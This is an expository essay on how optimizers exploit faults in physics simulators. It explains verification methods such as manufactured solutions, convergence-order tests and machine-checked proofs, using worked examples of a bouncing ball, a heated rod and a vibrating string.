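# Coding errors and modeling approximations as sources of simulator exploits

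## What a simulator exploit is and where a simulator can be wrong

A physics simulator is a program that calculates how a physical system would move or respond, given its present state and the forces or commands acting on it. Engineers use simulators to test bridges, aircraft and robots before building them. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have also connected simulators to optimizers, which generate many designs or behaviors, score each one in the simulator and concentrate on those that score well. Evolutionary algorithms copy and mutate the high scorers, reinforcement learning adjusts a controller toward the actions that received reward, and trajectory optimization adjusts a planned motion in small steps.

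A simulator exploit is a design or behavior whose high score depends on a difference between the simulator and the system it represents. If someone builds the design, it no longer scores well. An optimizer selects by score alone, so it does not distinguish a clever gait from one that exploits a fault in the code that simulates the ground if both score the same.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them, and several describe exploits. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks to swim, and some of them twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator's method for advancing motion through time accumulated errors at high speed, which gave the creatures free energy. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier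 and got suspiciously good ones almost immediately. They produced forces so large that the number overflowed its storage and came out as zero, which the program scored as a landing without stress. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had failed to rule out.

Some surprises in the collection come from a flawed score rather than flawed physics. When Sims rewarded average ground speed, evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, as a real tower would. Lehman and colleagues also put the carbon atoms in this group because the energy model supplied the score, but that model's physics was wrong, so the case counts as a simulator exploit under the definition above.

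The swimmers exploited a fault in a stepping method, the aircraft a fault in a piece of arithmetic, and the carbon atoms a fault in a physical model. Where a fault lies matters because it affects how the fault can be repaired. A programmer can correct a faulty line once somebody has found it, but a simplification in the physics is often deliberate, because the fuller version would be too slow to compute or because nobody knows it. People disagree about how much of the trouble with exploits would go away if simulators contained no coding errors.

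### From the real system to the running scene

A simulation result depends on a series of decisions. *Error and Uncertainty in Modeling and Simulation* (Oberkampf, DeLand and colleagues, 2002) divides the work into phases, from building a conceptual model of the system, through formulating its mathematics, choosing an algorithm and programming it, to computing the numerical solution. For the physics engines used in robotics, a slightly different division is convenient: the real system, the mathematical model, the numerical method, the code, and the configured scene, which consists of the bodies, parameters and settings that a user loads into the program.

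The National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012) gives an example of such a chain. An aluminum rod strikes a thick aluminum plate at high speed, and an analyst wants to know the depth of the hole. The analyst starts from the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, which hardly anyone disputes, then assumes the impact is violent enough to treat the metal as a compressible fluid with no strength or elasticity, though real aluminum has both. The resulting equations have no exact solution for this geometry, so the analyst divides space into a finite grid, which introduces error. Whoever turns the scheme into a program may make a coding mistake, and some of the dimensions, speed and material data entered for the rod may be wrong. The program in the example gives a depth of about 0.7 cm, which depends on all of these steps.

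Each link has its own error:

- Between the real system and the mathematical model stands the modeling approximation, a deliberate simplification of the physics. Treating the plate as a fluid is one.
- Between the mathematical model and the numerical method stands numerical error, the gap between the exact solution of the equations and what a correctly coded method computes with finite steps and finite precision.
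- Between the numerical method and the code stands the implementation bug, or coding error, a place where the program departs from its specification.
- Between the code and the scene stand configuration mistakes, such as a wrong mass or a misplaced hinge.

The specification in the third item is a statement of the equations, numerical method and tolerances that the code should implement. It includes the modeling approximations. A bug is a departure from the specification, so a program that correctly implements a false theory contains no bug. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) defines verification as determining whether an implementation accurately represents the developer's conceptual description of the model and its solution. Comparison with real-world measurements is a separate activity, called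 validation.

In everyday usage, "bug" has a looser meaning. Lehman and colleagues use it for the error behind Sims's twitching swimmers. The word would be right if Sims had specified a limit on the energy error and the code had exceeded it. But if he specified a simple stepping method with the step length the program used, the program did what he asked and the swimmers exploited numerical error.

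The scene is a separate link because a user can spoil a simulation without touching the code. *Computation*, the documentation chapter on the mathematics of MuJoCo, a widely used robotics engine, gives an example. Users can define the damping in a joint as a polynomial in the joint's velocity. Coefficients with unsuitable signs make the damper add mechanical energy. The program that compiles the scene does not check for this, and the developers leave the responsibility with the user. The engine then works as documented, but it simulates a joint that no one could build. The links are not entirely independent, though, because the length of the time step is also set in the scene but controls numerical error.

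### A ball on a springy floor

A small example can hold a bug, a numerical error and a modeling approximation at once. A ball of mass m = 1 kg falls 1 m and meets the floor at 4.43 m/s. The model treats the floor as a spring and a damper side by side. When the ball has sunk in by a depth d, the floor pushes up with the force

F = k·d + c·(rate of change of d), with k = 10,000 N/m and c = 10 N·s/m.

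Gravity acts during the fall, but the calculation leaves it out for the few hundredths of a second of contact. Bartz (2022), in *Coefficient of restitution of a linear dashpot on a rigid surface*, works through this model for a single ball. While ball and floor touch, the depth follows a damped oscillation,

d(t) = (v₀/ω)·e^(−βt)·sin(ωt), where β = c/2m = 5 per second and ω = √(k/m − β²) ≈ 99.9 per second,

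and v₀ is the impact speed. The depth returns to zero after π/ω, or 31.5 milliseconds. By then the speed has shrunk by the factor e^(−βπ/ω) = 0.854. Physicists call this ratio of rebound speed to impact speed the coefficient of restitution. Height goes with the square of speed, so the ball climbs back to 73 cm.

Suppose the programmer types a minus where the specification has a plus, so that the code computes k·d − c·(rate of change of d). Then β changes sign and the ratio becomes e^(+0.157) = 1.17. Each bounce is about 37% higher than the last, and after ten bounces the ball rises about 23 m. An optimizer maximizing jump height would need to do little more than drop a body. This is an implementation bug because the code differs from the specification. If the specification were for a powered trampoline that feeds energy into whatever lands on it, the minus could be correct.

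Next, suppose that the sign is right and the numerical method is the simplest available, explicit Euler. The program advances time in steps of length h. In each step it adds h times the current velocity to the depth, and h times the current acceleration to the velocity. Both quantities change during the step and the method ignores the change. For this ball the effect has a simple form, since every step multiplies the size of the oscillation by

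√(1 − h·c/m + h²·k/m).

The term with c is the model's damping. The term with k comes only from the time stepping and adds energy. The two cancel when h = c/k, which here is exactly 1 millisecond. With longer steps, the ball gains speed at each bounce even though the code is correct.

In the ratios below, time steps start when the ball touches the floor, and the speed is the ball's speed at the first step on which it is clear of the floor.

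| Time step | Rebound ratio, correct sign | Rebound ratio, reversed sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 1.17 | 1.63 |
| 1 ms | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| 0.5 ms | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| 0.1 ms | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Exact solution | 0.85 | 1.17 |

The value 1.17 appears twice, once for correct code with a coarse step and once for wrong code solved exactly, so someone who saw only the ball gaining height could not tell which fault caused it. Shortening the step distinguishes them. The left-hand column approaches 0.85, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, while the right-hand column settles at 1.17. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends this kind of test for data from reinforcement learning, which can favor behavior that depends on numerical artifacts. It recommends replaying a sample of the successful motions with a smaller time step or tighter tolerances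 and discarding those that no longer succeed. The test takes little computation and works well for the kind of error in the left-hand column, but a behavior that depends on the reversed sign would pass it.

Refinement can even make a faulty program look worse, so a plausible answer does not guarantee that the code is correct. The NPARC Alliance's *Verification Assessment*, a guide to checking fluid-flow codes, notes that errors can interact and cancel. Suppose a coding error doubles the damping in the ball simulation, and the program uses explicit Euler with a 1 ms step. The ratio is 0.84, close to the correct 0.85, because the extra damping removes almost exactly the energy that explicit Euler adds. As the step shrinks, the ratio falls to 0.73, which reveals the error.

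Explicit Euler shows more clearly why code can only be called buggy relative to a specification. According to MuJoCo's developers, their engine omits the method because semi-implicit Euler is strictly better. Semi-implicit Euler updates the velocity first and then moves the body with the new velocity instead of the old one. For the ball, that change brings the ratio to 0.85 even with a step of 2 ms. If a programmer's specification calls for semi-implicit Euler and they use the old velocity by mistake, the ratio is 1.17 because of a bug. A colleague whose specification calls for explicit Euler would write the same lines and get the same ratio without making a coding error. Because the two programs are identical, an optimizer could do the same things with either.

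In the final case, the sign is right and the solution is exact. The ball leaves at 3.78 m/s. At the instant when the depth reaches zero, the spring exerts no force, but the damper resists motion in either direction, so it pulls the ball down with 10 × 3.78, or about 38 N, nearly four times the ball's weight. The floor starts pulling about 1 ms earlier, when the ball is still 3.8 mm deep. A dry floor cannot pull a ball down. The pull comes from the choice of a linear force law, which permits it, and not from a mistake in the program or the arithmetic.

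In *Coefficient of restitution and linear dashpot model revisited*, Schwager and Pöschel (2007) treat the pull as an artifact of the model and point to a remedy already common in simulations of granular materials, replacing any negative force with zero. With that rule the ball's ratio rises from 0.854 to 0.859, a difference that few people would notice. The rule matters more under heavy damping. If gravity is still ignored during contact, the ball in this example never leaves the uncorrected floor once c reaches 200 N·s/m, but it always separates when the rule is applied.

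Many engines prevent the pull. The contact law in *Compliant Point Contact*, part of the manual for Drake, another robotics simulator, sets any negative force to zero. It also multiplies the damping by the spring force instead of adding the two. This removes a second oddity of the linear law, under which the floor in the ball example pushes with 44 N at first touch, before there is any dent.

The program is still an approximation after such repairs. The ball in the example sinks 4 cm into the floor, much further than it would sink into most real floors. Limiting the dent to 1 mm would take a stiffness of around 20 million N/m, and the contact would then last less than a millisecond, so the program would need far shorter time steps. Drake's developers describe the choice of stiffness for hard materials as a trade-off between physical accuracy and numerical difficulty. Their more elaborate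 contact model uses values of 10⁵ to 10⁷ pascals for nearly rigid bodies, while the ordinary elastic modulus of steel is about 2 × 10¹¹ pascals, though the two quantities are not quite the same thing. MuJoCo's developers compare their soft contacts with the rigid contacts of other engines and regard both as "different approximations to physical reality", each with strengths and weaknesses.

An unphysical feature does not always spoil a model's predictions. Bartz compared several versions of the spring-and-damper model, with and without gravity during contact and with and without the pull, against measurements of a cart bouncing on a spring. He fitted the damping separately for each version, getting values from 1.78 to 1.97 per second, and could not then tell their predicted bounce times apart on a plot. The measured coefficient of restitution falls off at low impact speeds, and only the versions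 with gravity predict this. For the 1 m drop, including gravity lowers the coefficient only slightly, from 0.854 to 0.850. The pull made no detectable difference, and a version with it matched the cart as well as the best version without it.

That is reassuring for carts bouncing in the ordinary way, but less so for an optimizer, which may find motions where the pull is large. The pull grows with the speed at which a body leaves the floor, so a search for climbing robots could exploit the way the ground holds a foot as it lifts. A reviewer who compared the code with its specification line by line would find the reversed sign but would not object to the 38 N pull, because it follows from the specification. Whether the coarse time step counts as an error depends on the accuracy the specification requires.

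## The view that testing removes coding errors and leaves model error to be measured

Engineers who simulate airflow, heat and structures have developed systematic tests for coding errors since the 1980s. The main writers in this tradition are Patrick Roache, Christopher Roy, William Oberkampf, Patrick Knupp and Kambiz Salari, several of whom worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They hold that mathematical tests, without any experiments, can find the coding errors that affect a program's answers. Once those errors are fixed, in their view, the program's answers differ from the real world because of numerical error, which an analyst can estimate, and model error, which experiments can measure.

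*Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) treats verification as a question of mathematics and validation as a question of physics. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) maintains the current terminology in its standard VVUQ 1-2022. Its teaching material, *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), divides verification into two activities. Code verification measures a program's error against a known solution to determine whether the program correctly implements the mathematical model. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular output of a particular application, where the exact solution is unknown.

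Roache (2019) argues in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* that analysts should verify the code first, then the solution, and only then compare with experiment.

### Why the code comes first

Suppose an engineer simulates a hot metal rod whose ends are held at zero degrees. To keep the model simple, the engineer includes conduction along the rod but leaves out the heat that escapes through the sides. In units where the rod's length and its diffusivity (how readily heat spreads through it) are both 1, conduction makes a sine-shaped temperature profile fade at a rate of π², or about 9.87. In the real rod, heat loss through the sides adds 1 to this rate, making it 10.87.

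The program divides the rod into 20 intervals, with 21 grid points. The programmer mistakenly computes the spacing in the conduction term by dividing the length by 21 instead of 20. This makes the spacing about 5% too small, and since the conduction term divides by its square, heat spreads about 10% too fast. The program's cooling rate is 10.90, within 0.3% of the measurement. Correcting the mistake would make the program cool the rod 9% too slowly, so the program would appear to have got worse.

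The agreement holds only for that rod. With the same 20 intervals, the faulty program cools a rod of half the length about 8% too fast and a rod of twice the length about 21% too slowly. An experiment on the first rod could not reveal either error, because it would measure only their sum.

In the general case Roache describes, developers believe they have validated a model M1, but their code contains an unknown error E1, so they have really validated M1 + E1. Another group that programs M1 correctly will get different results. Roache says this has happened in fluid dynamics, where coding errors and incomplete documentation have made it hard to get the same results from codes that supposedly use the same turbulence model.

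### A manufactured solution for the rod

To test the code without an experiment, the engineer needs an exact solution to compare with its output. Complicated equations have few known exact solutions, and those tend to be too simple to reveal some errors. In Roy's example, a fluid flows between a moving plate and a fixed one, and its velocity varies linearly across the gap. The viscosity term contains a second derivative, which is zero for a linear velocity, so a program with a mistake in that term could still give the right answer.

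The method of manufactured solutions avoids the shortage by starting from the answer. Roy lists six steps, which look like this for the rod:

1. Choose the equations. Here it is the heat equation, ∂T/∂t = α·∂²T/∂x², where T is temperature and α is the diffusivity, equal to 1.
2. Choose a solution. Any smooth function that exercises every term will do, for instance T = 100·e^(−t)·sin(πx) degrees. It need not be physically realistic.
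3. Derive the modified equations. For this T the left side of the heat equation is −T and the right side is −π²T. The two sides do not match, so the engineer adds a heat source Q = (π² − 1)·T to the right side. The chosen T is then an exact solution.
4. Solve the modified equations on several grids. At each time step the program adds to the temperature at point i the amount Δt·[α·(Tᵢ₊₁ − 2Tᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁)/Δx² + Qᵢ], where Δx is the grid spacing and Δt the time step.
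5. Calculate the error on each grid. At time 1 the exact temperature in the middle of the rod is 36.79 degrees.
6. Check whether the error shrinks at the rate that theory predicts.

The prediction comes from expanding the temperatures in step 4 as Taylor series. The leading errors are proportional to Δt and to Δx², so the method is first order in time and second order in space. Each time the engineer halves Δx and divides Δt by four, both errors should fall by a factor of four.

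To measure the actual rate, assume that the error on a fine enough grid of spacing h is DE = g·h^p, where g is a constant and p is the order. Let DE1 and DE2 be the errors on a fine and a coarse grid, and r = h2/h1 the refinement factor. Dividing one error by the other removes g:

DE2/DE1 = (h2/h1)^p = r^p, so p = ln(DE2/DE1) / ln r.

The table gives the size of the error in degrees for a correct program and three faulty ones, with Δt = Δx²/4. The first fault is the wrong spacing described above, the second is a diffusivity typed 1% too high, and the third is a heat source that the program reads one time step late.

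| Intervals | Correct | Wrong spacing | Diffusivity 1% high | Source one step late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.333 | 6.70 | 0.075 | 0.426 |
| 20 | 0.083 | 3.69 | 0.323 | 0.106 |
| 40 | 0.0207 | 1.94 | 0.384 | 0.0265 |
| 80 | 0.0052 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.0066 |
| p from the last two rows | 2.00 | 0.96 | −0.06 | 2.00 |

The wrong spacing lowers p from 2 to about 1. This program still approaches the right answer as the grid is refined, so a tester who checked only that the error was shrinking would pass it. The wrong diffusivity leaves an error of 0.4 degrees that no refinement removes, and p goes to zero. On the coarsest grid, that program is more accurate than the correct one because its two errors partly cancel. For reasons like these, Roy ranks the order test as the most demanding of the usual criteria, above expert judgment, the size of the error on a single grid, and simple convergence.

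The late source passes because its effect shrinks in proportion to the time step, exactly as the method's own error does, so p stays at 2 while every error is about 28% larger than it should be. Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan (2019), in *Rigorous Code Verification*, propose an additional test to detect such mistakes. This one is fairly harmless, since the program still converges to the right answer, but a simulator user who keeps the time step large for speed would still get the extra error.

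Solution verification uses the same algebra when the exact answer is unknown. Richardson extrapolation estimates the error in f1 as approximately (f2 − f1)/(r^p − 1), where f1 and f2 are the results on the fine and coarse grids. The correct program gives 36.871 degrees with 20 intervals and 36.809 with 40, so the estimated error is 0.02 degrees, which is right. The program with the wrong diffusivity gives 36.465 and 36.404. The estimate is again 0.02 degrees, but the true error is 0.38. The faulty program converges smoothly, at second order, to the wrong temperature, so the mistake can't be detected from its results alone. Roy therefore sees no point in solution verification on code that still contains such mistakes.

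### Planted mistakes and real ones

Salari and Knupp (2000), in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, blind-tested the method. According to Roache, Salari wrote and verified a fluid-flow program with many options. Knupp then planted errors in it, and Salari tested the altered versions without knowing what had changed. Of the 21 cases, one was a placebo with no mistake, and several involved something other than the solution itself, such as a wrong time step or an error in processing the output.

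The method exposed all ten of the planted mistakes that affected the accuracy of the solution, along with several less serious ones. It missed several others, which Roache calls formal mistakes, as the two men had expected. The method compares computed answers with exact ones, so it cannot detect a mistake that does not change the answers. An error in an iterative solver, for example, may make the program take longer to reach the same result. Roache does not count such mistakes as failures of code verification, because they affect only efficiency.

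Ten out of ten is a good result, but it comes from a single program, and one of the method's advocates chose the mistakes. *Verification of Euler / Navier-Stokes Codes using the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (Roy, Nelson and colleagues, 2004) describes two real mistakes found while testing two aerodynamics programs. In one, setting an unrelated option to zero also zeroed the correction that made the method second order, and p fell to 1. In the other, the program had switched on unrequested terms for a rotating frame of reference, which left an error that did not shrink as the grid was refined. The two errors behave like those in the second and third columns of the rod table. Roache and Steinberg had earlier used the method on about 1,800 lines of dense, machine-generated Fortran, which Roache thinks nobody could have checked by reading.

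The method helps only those who use it. Galbraith and Olliver Gooch (2016) summarized a workshop where research groups ran their flow codes on simple verification cases. Three groups withdrew their results after concluding that their codes had bugs they had no time to fix before the meeting. In *Verification and Validation Benchmarks*, Oberkampf and Trucano (2007) describe a test of three commercial flow codes on relatively simple problems. The poor results shocked some readers but did not surprise Oberkampf and Trucano. Roache, citing a 2015 reassessment by Roy, advises users not to assume that anyone has verified a commercial, open-source or government code.

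Part of the reason is the work involved. The program must accept arbitrary source terms, and someone must derive a new one for each option added to the equations. William Rider, a reviewer whom Roache quotes, considers these terms difficult and error-prone. Roache acknowledges the burden but points out that one manufactured solution can replace a suite of simpler tests. He estimates that it could cut the number of grid studies from 1,000 to 100 for a code with 100 combinations of options.

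### What a passed test covers

Researchers in this tradition disagree about whether code verification ever ends. Roache says it does, for a given version of the code and set of options, and compares it to proving the quadratic formula. Roy and colleagues agree but note a rival view, that verification gathers evidence and raises confidence but is never complete. Knupp and Ober (2008) work in the spirit of the rival view in *A Code Verification Checklist*. They ask developers to list every feature an application needs and to grade the tests each feature has passed from 0 to 3. The code as a whole receives the grade of its lowest-graded feature.

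Either way, the result applies only to what the tester ran. In the rod test, both ends stay at zero degrees and the diffusivity is constant, so the test would miss a mistake in how the code handles a changing end temperature or varying diffusivity. After their successful tests, Roy and colleagues listed what they had not verified, including nonuniform grids, accuracy in time, and varying viscosity and conductivity.

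A test that runs a line of code also doesn't check it for every input. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) cautions that coverage metrics, which record which parts of a program the tests have run, generally ignore input values. This matters for optimizers such as the one that evolved Feldt's aircraft controllers, which relied on forces so large that a number overflowed. A test with moderate forces would have run the same line without an overflow, and manufactured solutions normally have moderate values, chosen so that the terms in the equations are of similar size. Roy and colleagues state that the method of manufactured solutions does not test robustness.

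The tests also do not check the equations. Once the spacing is corrected, the rod program can pass every order test even though it ignores the heat lost through the sides. In the model, doubling the rod's length always cuts its cooling rate to a quarter, whereas the real rod's cooling rate cannot fall below 1. An optimizer looking for the rod that stays warm longest would choose the longest one available, for which the model is least accurate.

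In this tradition, validation measures the model error. Experimenters measure the real system and report the conditions they actually achieved and the uncertainty of their measurements. Analysts then compare the verified program's predictions with the results to quantify the model's error under those conditions. Roy and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a turbulence model that predicts surface heating to within 10% for the flows on which it was calibrated, but is off by far more when a shock wave separates the flow from the surface. Oberkampf and Trucano observe that when predictions and measurements disagree, analysts often adjust the model's parameters until they match. In Oberkampf and Trucano's view, this is useful for predicting very similar cases but rarely fixes the underlying weakness, because too many approximations could be responsible for the mismatch.

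Separating coding errors from model error seems a sound method for programs like the rod's, where the equations are smooth and the inputs stay in a known range. The equations in physics engines for robots are not smooth, and optimizers can push inputs outside the known range.

### Collisions and friction

The formula for p depends on a Taylor series, which requires the solution to have derivatives. Solutions involving contact between rigid bodies can lack them. Velocities jump when the bodies collide, dry friction reverses direction when the sliding does, and a contact force switches on when the bodies touch. Roy wrote in 2004 that manufactured solutions for non-smooth problems were an open research issue.

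The observed order of convergence can vary widely even when a program contains no coding error. Suppose a puck slides without friction at 1 m/s toward a wall 47 cm away and rebounds at the same speed. The program moves it exactly between collisions and reverses its velocity at the end of the step in which it reaches the wall. With steps of 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 milliseconds, the puck's position after the rebound is wrong by 6, 6, 1 and 1 cm. The observed order is 0, then 2.6, then 0 again, because the size of the error depends on when the collision occurs within a time step.

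Averaging over many wall distances would bring the observed order back to about 1. But any coding mistake whose effect also shrinks in proportion to the step could then pass the test, as the late heat source did. A higher-order method reveals such mistakes, but not if each collision introduces a first-order error.

Researchers in fluid dynamics have made progress with a related problem, shock waves. Roache cites several methods, including one that divides the calculation into regions at the discontinuity. This is harder to do in a contact simulator because the computed motion determines when each contact begins and ends.

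Several works from 2026 extend code verification to parts of the contact problem. *A higher order polytopal method for contact mechanics with Tresca friction* (2026) includes a manufactured solution for a block with a crack through it. The crack's faces touch without friction in one half and stand apart in the other. The gap grows with the fourth power of the distance from the dividing line, so the displacement stays smooth enough for an order test even though the contact condition switches from closed to open. Droniou, Kumar and Masson (2026), in *An Arbitrary-Order Augmented Lagrangian Discrete De Rham Scheme for Contact Mechanics*, add friction with a fixed maximum force. They prove the rate at which their method's error should shrink, which gives a tester a formal order to compare with, and their numerical tests confirm the rates. Both works concern elastic material such as fractured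 rock, and the second treats it as static.

Other tests check motion or contact forces. *Hyperbolic dynamic friction models for viscoelastic sliding and rolling contact* (2026) compares computed friction forces with exact solutions for steady sliding and rolling, on grids of 51 to 401 points. *A Dynamic Toolkit for Transmission Characteristics of Precision Reducers* (2026), which describes a gear simulator, checks its contact-force functions against independent calculations and finds normalized errors below one part in 100,000. It also checks that the forces point the right way and vanish when the parts separate. If such checks included damping, they could catch a reversed sign like the one in the bouncing-ball example. The toolkit's checks do not cover the simulator's search for the points where its more complicated gear profiles touch.

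*Code-Verification Techniques for Particle-in-Cell Simulations with Direct Simulation Monte Carlo Collisions* (Freno, McDoniel and colleagues, 2026), from Sandia, describes a way to test code that simulates random collisions between gas particles. In any one time step, most particles are unaffected and a few change velocity abruptly. The test runs the collision routine many times at each step and compares the average outcome with the expected change, which the team derives exactly. They tried this on code with and without deliberate errors. Averaging works because the collisions are random and their statistics are known. By contrast, when a robot's foot strikes the floor depends on everything the robot has done before, and the foot may stick, slip and lift off within a few time steps. An order test for a walking robot would need an exact solution that includes all of these events.

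## The view that coding errors can be ruled out by proof

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked step by step by a computer, that a program meets its specification for every input the specification permits. It does not require an exact solution to compare with the program's output. People who write these proofs hold that, unlike testing, the proofs can rule out whole classes of coding errors.

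A function that takes two double-precision numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need around 10²² years to test them all. A proof covers every input at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for any two numbers. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a campaign to apply such proofs to the code that comes with the Rust programming language. The participants found no unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, but they see the guarantee as the campaign's main value, since earlier tests covered only the inputs that someone had run.

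For the floor in the bouncing-ball example, a programmer might specify that for every depth d from 0 to 10 cm and every speed up to 10 m/s, the function returns k·d + c·(rate of change of d) to within a millionth of a newton. The code with the reversed sign cannot be proved to meet this specification, because it returns the wrong force at almost every speed, so the programmer can discover the mistake without having to think of an input that reveals it.

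Researchers often write such proofs in a proof assistant like Coq, Isabelle or Lean. The assistant's kernel, a small program, checks every step, so a reader need not trust the person or AI system that found the proof. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) describes a checked proof as establishing a conclusion from formal definitions and hypotheses. The conclusion still follows even if one of those definitions is wrong.

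### A proved program for a vibrating string

Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2011), in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution*, proved the correctness of a C program that computes the motion of a string whose ends cannot move. To their knowledge, nobody had fully machine-checked a program of this kind before. The string obeys the equation ∂²p/∂t² = c²·∂²p/∂x², where p is the sideways displacement and c the speed of waves along the string. The program divides the string into intervals of length Δx and advances time in steps of Δt. At each grid point it computes

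new = 2·now − before + a·(left − 2·now + right), where a = (c·Δt/Δx)²,

and "left" and "right" are the present displacements of the neighboring points.

One part of the proof shows that the program never has a run-time fault, such as reading outside an array or producing a number too large to store. The tool Frama-C turned the annotated program into 149 statements to prove, 105 of them about safety. Automatic tools proved 117 of the 149, and the team proved the other 32 in Coq.

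This kind of proof would have exposed the overflow that Feldt's aircraft controllers relied on. The tool requires a proof that each arithmetic operation stays in range. The programmer can prove this for the braking force only by limiting the commands that a controller may send. Something must then enforce that limit, because the theorem does not apply to calls that break its preconditions.

Another part of the proof bounds the rounding error. Each update can be off by at most 78 × 2⁻⁵², but these errors largely cancel. Boldo and colleagues tracked how each error spreads along the string and proved that the total after k steps is at most 78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (k + 1)(k + 2). For 1,000 steps that is about 9 × 10⁻⁹, on displacements that stay between −2 and 2. A simpler analysis, assuming that the errors double at every step, gives a useless bound of around 10²⁸⁵ for the same number of steps.

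The remaining part bounds the method error, the error the scheme would make even in exact arithmetic. This error is at most C·(Δx² + Δt²) on fine enough grids, and the team extracted the value of C from the Coq proof. The bound holds if the exact solution is smooth enough and a wave travels less than one grid interval per time step. An order test estimates the exponent 2 from a few grids and one chosen solution, whereas the theorem covers every fine enough grid and every smooth enough solution. A similar proof for the rod program would also catch the mistake of reading the heat source one step late, because the code would not match the scheme.

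The guarantee can be loose. In the team's test case, the proved bound on the total error never falls below about 0.02, though the actual error was about a million times smaller. The proof also took more than 18,000 lines of Coq, for a program whose main part is a few dozen lines long. The team left one lemma about polynomials as an axiom, because mathematicians had proved it on paper and proving it in Coq would have taken enormous effort. They also assumed that the processor follows the standard for floating-point arithmetic and that the compiler does not rearrange the calculation.

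The convergence proof applies only to this equation. *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (2021) provides a more general tool, a machine-checked proof of the theorem connecting a scheme's stability with its convergence.

### Proofs for equations of motion

Kellison and Appel (2022) proved correct a C program that simulates a mass on an undamped spring in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*. This system is the springy floor without its damper or the moment when the ball leaves. The program uses the leapfrog method, a stepping method common in simulations of moving particles, and takes 1,000 steps of 1/32 of a time unit.

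The proof connects four descriptions of the motion: the differential equation, the leapfrog method in exact arithmetic, the same method in floating-point arithmetic, and the C program. For a motion of amplitude 1, time stepping contributes an error of at most 0.0306 and rounding at most 0.00014. The theorem bounds the total error at 0.0308.

Suppose someone reverses the sign of the spring force. If the mistake is only in the C program, the proof fails because the program doesn't match the floating-point description. If both descriptions of the leapfrog method also contain the mistake, the proof fails at the differential equation, because the computed motion diverges from the true motion. If the differential equation has the wrong sign as well, a correct proof is possible, but it is about a spring that pushes the mass away.

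Immler and Hölzl had taken a more general approach in 2012. In *Numerical Analysis of Ordinary Differential Equations in Isabelle/HOL*, they proved that a broad class of equations has unique solutions and analyzed the error of the explicit Euler method. Immler then built a verified solver that computes, on each run, a region certain to contain the exact solution. In 2018 he used it to check the numerical part of Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, have a chaotic attractor. Such a solver can handle many equations, but it has to carry error bounds through every calculation. Kellison and Appel prove their bound in advance, so their program runs without this overhead, but the theorem covers only that program.

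### Rigid bodies in contact

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a correctness proof for a full rigid-body engine with contact, though several projects cover pieces of the problem. *Repeated Binary Direct Collinear Impacts Under Incremental Contact Laws With Residual Indentation* (2026) treats two bodies that collide repeatedly along a line and may stay dented, so it leaves out friction and rotation. Its theorems about the contact laws have counterparts in Lean, but the physical reasoning behind the model does not. One of the Lean theorems assumes that the equation of motion has local solutions, because Lean's mathematical library lacks the result needed to prove this.

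*Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* (2025) verifies formulas for the energy of molecules. The proofs are about real numbers, but the program uses floating point, and the team leaves the molecules' motion to future work. Appel (2024) applies the layered approach from the leapfrog proof to Jacobi iteration and Cholesky decomposition. Both are used to solve systems of linear equations, which many physics engines do at every time step.

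Contact makes the error bounds harder to prove. Kellison and Appel note that their analysis extends to other equations if the rate of change varies continuously, and not too steeply, with the state. The linear floor breaks this condition because its force jumps from 0 to 44 N when the ball touches it. Dry friction also breaks it if the force reverses abruptly when the sliding changes direction. Drake's contact law, in which the damping grows with the dent, satisfies the condition as long as speeds stay limited.

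Proving that code matches an algorithm does not require the dynamics to be smooth. In the leapfrog proof, the part that connects the C program to its floating-point description uses no facts about real numbers and takes 47 lines for 21 lines of C. A contact engine's specification could likewise state its algorithm operation by operation. A proof would then rule out a reversed sign in the code even where bodies collide, stick and slip, which is where order tests are least effective. This seems to me the best argument for using proof in robotics simulators, although such a specification might be nearly as long as the program, and any mistake in it would count as correct behavior.

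### Proving that a model has a physical property

Code can be proved to match its equations even if those equations make the floor pull on a departing ball. An attempt to prove that the floor never pulls would fail, and would lead to the fast rebounds in which it does pull. Trying to prove a physical property can therefore expose a modeling approximation.

Proofs of conserved quantities can also exclude an exploit that an error bound would allow. The exact equations for a mass on a spring keep its energy constant. This energy is proportional to p² + q², where p is momentum and q is position. The leapfrog method does not conserve it exactly, and Kellison and Appel's bound allows it to rise by up to 0.8% over 1,000 steps. The bound is looser than necessary. Simple algebra shows that in exact arithmetic the method keeps p² + (1 − h²/4)·q² constant, where h is the time step. The program starts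 with the spring stretched and the mass at rest, so the energy never exceeds its initial value, and an optimizer could not gain energy from the time stepping by running for longer.

Boldo and colleagues proved a similar property of the string, that a discrete version of its energy stays constant when no outside force acts, again in exact arithmetic. They needed this result to bound the method error.

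The theorem has to cover the numerical method as well as the equations. One could correctly prove from the equations that the bouncing ball loses energy at every bounce, but explicit Euler with a 2 ms step still adds energy.

Property proofs are limited because somebody has to think of the property. Setting negative forces to zero makes it easy to prove that the floor never pulls. That proof doesn't rule out the 44 N push at first touch, which would remain until somebody asked whether the force starts from zero. In Punch's search for carbon structures, trying to prove that the energy rises steeply as two atoms approach each other would have revealed the fault in the energy model, had anyone thought to try it.

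### Where faults turn up in verified software

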